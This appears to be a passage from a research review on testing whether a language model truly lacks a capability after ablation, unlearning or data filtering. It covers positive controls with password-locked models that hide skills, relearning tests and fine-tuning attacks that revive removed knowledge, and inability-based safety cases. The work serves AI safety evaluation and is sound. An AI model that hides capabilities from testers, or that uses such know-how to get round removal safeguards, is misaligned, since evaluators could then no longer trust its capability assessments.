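Trying more elicitation methods would strengthen the evidence. If ten methods all score zero, the 1.8% bound holds for the best of the ten, with no correction for running ten tests. If the best method's true success rate were above 1.8%, that method alone would have had less than a 5% chance of failing every problem.

This covers only the ten methods. A developer might also have adjusted the ablation until those ten failed, so another team should hold some methods back and apply them at the end. The UK AI Security Institute privately tested Che and colleagues' unlearned models in this way. Held-back methods can't show that the capability is absent either. Even if ten of them were a random sample of all the methods the budget allows, ten failures would be compatible with up to 26% of those methods succeeding, and an attacker needs only one that works.

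Elicitation methods that fail separately can also succeed together. O'Brien and colleagues tested models whose training text contained little hazardous biology, and models that had unlearned it by *circuit breaking* (which Che and colleagues call Representation Rerouting). Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using a passage, supplied with the question, that contained the answer. But no model withstood being fine-tuned and then given questions with such a passage.

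### Checking that the effort would have worked

When elicitation fails, a *positive control* helps show whether the effort was too weak. The tester applies the same effort to a model known to hide the skill, such as a password-locked one.

Let h be the probability, before testing, that the ablation only hid the skill, and let r be the share of hidden skills that the effort revives in the controls. If the effort always fails when the skill is gone, then after a failure

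$$P(\text{hidden}) = \frac{(1-r)\,h}{(1-r)\,h + (1-h)}$$

With h = 50%, a failure lowers the probability to 9% if the effort revives nine hidden skills in ten, but only to 44% if it revives two in ten. Someone might also reasonably start higher, at h = 90%, because seven of the eight unlearned models in Che and colleagues' comparison regained most of what they had lost. A failure would then leave the probability at 47%, even if the effort revives nine hidden skills in ten.

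The calculation assumes that the skill in the control is about as hard to revive as the one in the ablated model would be. But a password lock added with brief fine-tuning may be much easier to undo than thousands of broken connections. A network with a lesion that can't have destroyed much would be a closer match. For example, zeroing a super weight removes at most 16 bits, so a recipe that can't repair that damage is too weak to reveal anything about a larger ablation. Super weights affect nearly everything the model does, though, so this control would test general repair better than the recovery of one skill.

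### Models that never saw the material

All the evidence discussed so far comes from tests on the finished model. A model's training history can also support a claim of absence, because a network can't have hidden knowledge of something it never had a chance to learn.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They first flagged every document that contained two or more terms from a list of technical keywords about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. A looser filter used a small classifier to restore some of the flagged documents in the final stage. Neither filter noticeably lowered scores on unrelated subjects.

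They then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 documents about the missing subject, making two passes that took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted this training throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods that add safeguards after training.

In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia articles instead of hazardous biology. The models that had unlearned hazardous biology by circuit breaking soon began to answer the biology questions again, but the scores of the filtered models, whose training data had contained almost none of the subject, didn't change. The circuit-broken models were in effect a positive control, because they were known to have learned the subject and their recovery showed that this fine-tuning could revive such knowledge.

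The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, so filtering had fairly little knowledge to remove. The filtered models did well when the question came with a passage containing the answer, so a claim that they lack the capability has to exclude settings where users can supply documents.

A filter also has to be thorough, because models can learn from small fragments of text. GPT-2 picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They compared filters that remove whole medical documents with filters that remove only the medical words and phrases, wherever these occur. In models with 1.8 billion parameters, the document filter made medical predictions as poor as those of an unfiltered model trained with 1/30 of the compute. Replacing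 every medical token with a placeholder made them as poor as those of an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute.

This affects the choice of a never-trained control. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted them as well as the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much text as a model unlearned with RMU, and the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much. So the same RMU model has a savings ratio of 1.5 or 13, depending on the control. With only the first figure, an experimenter might conclude that RMU had removed most of the model's medical knowledge. That figure is most likely low because the document-filtered model had also learned a good deal of medicine.

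### When relearning is slower than learning

If an altered model relearns no faster than a good control, it seems to have no head start. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) complicate this inference in *DETER*. They trained networks on text without the most strongly medical documents. In some runs, they also took one step of gradient ascent after every 50 ordinary steps to make a sample of the removed documents less probable. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each network had to train on to predict such papers as well as a network trained on unfiltered text. The table gives the results for networks with one billion parameters.

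| Training | Tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| Document filter | 0.10 |
| Document filter, then RMU | 0.15 |
| Token filter | 0.23 |
| Document filter with gradient ascent during training | 2.09 |

The last network needed 20 times as much text as the first. Missing knowledge can't explain that difference, since neither network had learned medicine from those documents. Gradient ascent seems to have made the subject harder to learn. An altered model could therefore keep a capability but resist fine-tuning on it, and the two effects might cancel to give a savings ratio of 1. Testing how fast the model learns an unrelated subject would detect a general resistance to training, but not one limited to the target subject.

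### Training a skill into removable parameters

Filtering requires a separate training run for every capability a developer may want to leave out. *Gradient routing* instead trains on all the data and confines what the model learns about one subject to parameters chosen in advance, which the developer can then delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a network with 0.7 billion parameters that learned virology this way. After deleting those parameters and repairing the network with some training on general text, the researchers retrained it on two examples of hazardous biology. Its loss on such text was still 0.182 higher than before deletion, compared with 0.032 on general text, though two examples are very little retraining.

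Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, ran a much more demanding test. They trained a network with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Call the reserved weights θ_F and all the others θ_R. After each biology article, they erased part of the gradient before updating the weights:

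$$\big(\nabla_{\theta_F}\mathcal{L},\; \nabla_{\theta_R}\mathcal{L}\big) \;\longrightarrow\; \big(\nabla_{\theta_F}\mathcal{L},\; 0\big)$$

Biology articles could therefore change only the reserved weights, θ_F. The researchers switched these weights off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the network learned to work without θ_F, and trained normally on the rest. Finally, they set θ_F to zero. This is an ordinary ablation of located parameters, except that training had put the knowledge of biology there.

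They fine-tuned the ablated network and three comparison networks on equal parts biology and other text until each predicted biology text as well as a normally trained network.

| Network | Biology tokens needed (millions) |
|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 13 |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science | 92 |
| Trained with reserved weights, then ablated | 92 |

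The ablated network had no measurable head start over networks that had never trained on the biology articles. Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million, so relearning it took about two thirds as much biology text as the original training contained. This result is the best evidence in this literature that zeroing chosen weights can remove what a network learned. However, the network was small, and the experiment measured how well it predicts text, not whether it can perform a task.

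*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to networks with up to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp a small removable module each. At every size, networks with a module removed performed similarly to networks trained on filtered data, even after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. Roland and colleagues expect that a much larger budget would partly restore the subject even in the filtered networks. Removing Lisp is the closest these experiments come to removing programming, but the networks still learned other programming languages from the main training text.

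These methods require the developer to decide before training what to remove. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move a skill into removable parts after training, using three mixture-of-experts models. They added eight experts to each layer, trained only those on hazardous biology, trained the original experts on general text, and then deleted the new ones. In one model this lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts left it at 78.9%. The new experts therefore mattered, but 64.3% is still far above guessing. The score fell to 29.6% only after a round of RMU, whose effects were easy to reverse in other experiments.

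Jin and colleagues also report that their method still works after fine-tuning. After 250 million tokens of general instruction data, the score of a Qwen model unlearned with RMU rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, while the score with their method rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. But they fine-tuned the RMU model after unlearning, whereas they fine-tuned their own model with the new experts attached and deleted those experts afterward. Like Kum and colleagues' experiments on adapted models, this comparison doesn't cover fine-tuning after the deletion.

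### Certified removal

All of this evidence comes from particular tests. *Certified removal* is a mathematical guarantee that would cover every test at once. Let A(D) be the model that a randomized training procedure A produces from data D, let F be the records to remove, and let U be the alteration. The removal is certified at level ε if, for every set T of possible models,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{P\big[\,U(A(D)) \in T\,\big]}{P\big[\,A(D \setminus F) \in T\,\big]} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}$$

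The denominator describes a model retrained from scratch without F. Let T be the set of models that a given elicitation procedure can bring above the score τ. With ε = 0.1, the altered model is at most 1.105 times as likely to be in T as the retrained one. This bound holds for every elicitation procedure, including those not yet invented.

For simple models, such guarantees are within reach. Suppose a model consists of one number θ, which training sets to the average of 10, 20 and 30 by minimizing half the sum of squared errors. The result is 20. To remove the 30, take the gradient of its loss at θ = 20, which is 20 − 30 = −10, divide it by the curvature of the remaining loss, which is 2, and add the result to θ:

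$$\theta' = 20 + \frac{-10}{2} = 15$$

This is exactly the average of 10 and 20, so the correction gives the same result as retraining. For other bowl-shaped losses, the correction leaves a small error, and random noise added in training can mask that error if the error's size has a known limit.

Language models violate nearly every assumption behind this. Their loss has many minima instead of one, and two training runs on the same data can end at different ones. For a model with 8 billion weights, the curvature of the loss is a matrix with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. The known error bounds also assume that F is a short list of records, but programming appears in a vast number of documents that nobody has fully listed.

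Ablation fails the definition because a network retrained without F would practically never have 23.7 million weights equal to exactly zero, so counting zeros is enough to tell the ablated and retrained networks apart. That difference has little to do with capability, which makes the definition stricter than a claim of absence needs. The definition is also too weak in another respect, because it requires only that the altered model resemble one trained without F, and a model trained without F might still be able to program.

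One design that Roland and colleagues tested meets the definition by construction. They trained a network only on the main text, froze it, and added a separate LoRA correction for each sensitive subject. Deleting a correction leaves exactly the network that never trained on that subject. But this guarantee depends on the labels. When half the training data had no labels, the network without its corrections predicted the sensitive subjects as well as a fully trained network had after 85% of its training. With removable modules and gradient routing, the figure was 60%, apparently because unlabeled documents mostly changed the module that already handled their subject.

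### Does absence mean anything if any model can learn?

With enough data and computing power, anyone can teach a large network to program. One might conclude that no large network lacks this capability, and that it is meaningless to ask whether one does.

The useful claim compares how much training a network needs to regain a skill with how much it would need to learn the skill from nothing. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, teaching biology to the RMU network would have needed about six sevenths less biology text than teaching it to a strictly filtered network. The ablated network would have needed no less text than the filtered one. This difference between the RMU and ablated networks holds regardless of what either could eventually learn.

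But a capability can be absent in this sense and still be cheap to acquire. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict missing parts of protein sequences, using data that excluded proteins from viruses. Fine-tuning their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, on the excluded proteins brought it up to the level of a model trained on unfiltered data, for $47 to $79 of computing time. Although the filter had kept that knowledge out of the model, it offered little protection against anyone who had the excluded data.

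Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, given suitable documents. The true cost may be higher, because they treat 305 million tokens as enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted training on up to that many tokens. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing time is a weak barrier, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. A claim of absence should therefore state the absolute cost of acquiring the capability as well as the savings ratio.

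### Does any finite test suffice?

The opposite objection is that testing can never establish absence, because nobody can try every procedure the budget allows. Testing indeed cannot prove absence, and only something like certified removal would answer the objection.

Developers don't need proof for most decisions, however. They need an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, with its assumptions in the open. Engineers call such an argument a *safety case*, and an *inability argument* is a safety case which holds that a system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. For an ablated model, the argument might run as follows:

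1. Users can spend at most B on eliciting the capability.
2. Skilled testers spent ten times B, using several methods and some that the developer hadn't seen, and the score stayed below τ.
3. The same effort revived the skill in models known to be hiding it.
4. The model relearned the skill no faster than a model that had never learned it.

The tenfold budget in the second step allows for users who are cleverer than the testers. Each step can still be wrong, but a critic can name the step they doubt and look for evidence against it.

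The first step holds much better for closed models than for open ones. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can test with fine-tuning while its users can only write prompts, which gives its tests a wide margin over anything users can try. Once it publishes the weights, users can do anything the testers did and keep trying for years. O'Brien and colleagues similarly present resistance to tampering as progress toward inability arguments for closed models, but describe filtering and circuit breaking as useful but breakable safeguards for open ones.

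Several works argue that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that it lacks the machinery for a harmful behavior. The results from *DETER* are a reason for caution, because training can make a subject harder for a model to learn without reducing what it already knows about it. Resistance is more convincing when combined with the third and fourth steps.

In 2025 statements quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, developers put the burden of proof on showing that a dangerous capability was absent. Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model could significantly help people with basic training to make weapons. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Developers were less careful about showing that filtering works. Several had mentioned filtering harmful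 material out of their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

### What ablation can still contribute

If a network was trained to confine a capability to one region, ablating that region is the removal step, and the evidence that it worked comes from the training history and the relearning test. Mistral-7B is an ordinary model, and nobody steered its knowledge of programming into the region that Kum and colleagues zeroed, so any evidence that the knowledge is absent would have to come from tests of the ablated model.

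Ablation can still refute a claim of absence with little effort. If a model continues to solve problems after an experimenter zeroes the located weights, the capability is present and no further test is necessary. If the score collapses, more demanding tests become worth running. One is to retrain the model with those weights held at zero and compare the result with a never-trained control, which is possible only after someone has located the weights.
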